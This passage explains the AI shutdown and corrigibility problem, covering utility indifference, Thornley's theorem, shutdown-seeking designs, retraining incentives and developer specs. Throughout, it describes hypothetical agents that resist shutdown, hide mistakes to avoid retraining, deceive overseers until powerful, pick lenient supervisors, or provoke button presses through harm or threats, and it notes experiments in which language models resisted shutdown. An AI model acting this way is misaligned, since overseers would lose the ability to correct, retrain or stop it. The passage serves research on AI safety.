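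A person who knows that the robot is trying to learn from her could choose actions that reveal more about her goal. If she had the second goal, she would pick B, because B rules out the first. A robot that expects this can infer the first goal when she picks A. A better model of people also lets the robot learn faster, so it may stop deferring sooner. Such a model makes the robot's final estimate more likely to be right, but it does not preserve the person's control.

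Vendrov (2022), in *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument*, defends the uncertainty approach against Yudkowsky's objection, while allowing that it may have other, unresolvable difficulties. A comment on the post explains the disagreement: once the evidence is in, uncertainty gives no further protection, so designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to write, and are interested in corrigibility because it might let people correct an agent whose procedure is wrong.

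### Obedience that does not depend on the agent's estimate

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts correction even when its objective is wrong. As a simplified case, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions for its objective:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
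4. It builds other agents, or changes itself, only in ways that preserve obedience to shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

A simple design rewards the agent for normal work while the shutdown button is unpressed and for shutting down once someone presses it. Suppose the agent expects to earn 10 from normal work. If shutting down earns 5, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. A shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the amount the agent expects to earn from normal work changes.

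Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adjusts the reward as the agent's prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a compensation if someone presses the button:

compensation = expected value of normal work if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give anything up to change the chance of a press. The extra reward that makes Sarsa ignore interruptions uses the same idea. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent does shut down when someone presses the button, and that until then it acts as if nobody will press it. They also identify two serious failures.

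One is that the agent doesn't care whether the machines it builds can be shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the software obey shutdown commands costs 1 unit of normal value. Machinery that kept running after a shutdown would be a disaster, worth −1,000. With these invented numbers, the compensation hides the disaster:

| | Machinery obeys shutdown | Machinery ignores shutdown |
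|---|---|---|
| Normal value if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown value if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent gets one more unit by using machinery that ignores the command, whether or not anyone presses the button. It would choose that machinery even if the disaster were a thousand times worse.

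The other failure is that the agent can use the button to make up for bad luck. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an expected value of 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal work when the button is unpressed is 10. The compensation raises the value when the button is pressed to 10 as well. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit itself to doing damage after any bad luck, so that people press the button for it.

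Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes later attempts with similar problems. In one, the agent always calculates as if the chance of the button being pressed were 25%, so that it has no reason to change that chance. It could then buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and calculate as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that these problems are not unique to Armstrong's method. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem's six assumptions, which include that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from what it would do later, and cares about interfering with the button only for the results. If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects after a press,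 it will try to cause one. A designer who wants to avoid both has to make the agent exactly indifferent between the button being pressed and not pressed, or give up one of the assumptions.

### Proposals since 2024

Thornley's own proposal gives the agent no preference between runs of different lengths. It might prefer making ten paperclips in an hour to making five, but have no preference between either and a run that ends after ten minutes. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that such an agent needs no uncertainty about its objective, so learning more wouldn't weaken its willingness to be shut down. The proposal assumes that developers can train such unusual preferences into an agent and that the preferences will last.

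In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control and reached its off switch, it would press the switch and stop, which would also warn its developers of what it can do. Their design deliberately drops the condition that an agent should not seek its own shutdown. The agent might threaten or deceive people into pressing the switch, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

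*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to turn any goal into a version that accepts changes. The paper claims that this method meets all of the conditions except the one about building other agents, which an extension addresses. The off-switch game, by contrast, assumes the agent is already trying to do what a person wants, and getting an agent to do that is an unsolved problem. The transformation also works when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself, unlike an earlier design that had to leave out both the agent and the shutdown signal. But the original goal still has to make the agent keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down, and ensure that shutting it down does no harm.

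*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason to pursue corrigibility separately from human values in general. Designers would only have to specify that the agent stay open to correction, shutdown and modification, which is a narrower task than specifying all of morality. Whoever controls the switch then bears more of the responsibility, because an agent that accepts every correction will also accept bad ones.

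Thorstad questions whether agents need such unusual designs. His dog will drop something disgusting when asked, even though the dog would rather eat it if nobody had asked. An agent might likewise prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop when asked. This would meet the condition about shutting down on request, but it would not by itself meet the one about leaving the button alone. The agent might still try to avoid being asked, just as a dog may learn to eat things where nobody can see.

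Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents worse at their work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters most. He thinks the arguments for expecting a catastrophe need further assumptions, because an agent that gives some weight to human welfare could have strong reasons to accept being stopped before it did great harm.

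### An agent that expects to be retrained

A correction that changes an agent's objective can give it a stronger reason to resist than a one-off override does. Suppose an agent expects to do 1,000 more tasks, each worth 1 point by its current objective. If someone stops it on one task, it loses 1 point. If its developers instead retrain it, and its later work is worth only 0.7 points per task by its original objective, it loses 300 points. An agent that would accept being stopped once might therefore hide a mistake that could lead to retraining.

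Soares and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the agent knows that its programmers intended a different objective, because it judges the proposed change by its current objective and sees a loss. They mention that such an agent might behave as its programmers wish until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Penalties for deception may not prevent this, because the agent would still gain by misleading people in ways the penalties did not cover.

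An agent that learns its objective from people has a related incentive to influence which values it learns, the behavior that gives *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) its title. For example, if one supervisor's answers would change the agent's objective more than another's, the agent could gain by asking only the second supervisor. Yudkowsky extends this to the agent's learning rule. An agent may accept every answer that the rule counts as evidence and still resist when engineers try to replace the rule.

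These arguments apply to agents that foresee retraining and care about what happens afterwards. Training may also counteract the incentive. Paul Christiano has argued that if developers reward an agent for deferring and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, it can become stably corrigible and help correct its remaining faults. *The Veto Variable* treats this as a serious alternative to its own, more pessimistic conjecture. It concludes that no existing result settles which is right, and that much depends on whether deference learned in training carries over to new situations.

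Thorstad notes that in experiments where language models resisted shutdown, clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the resistance.

Some developers state that their models should accept correction. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately responsible for them to correct, retrain or shut them down. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic wants this priority not to depend on Claude being uncertain about its own judgement, which is close to what Soares and colleagues were looking for. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that models must not adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. Both companies have to instil these principles through training,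 so there is no proof that a model will follow them in situations the training didn't cover.
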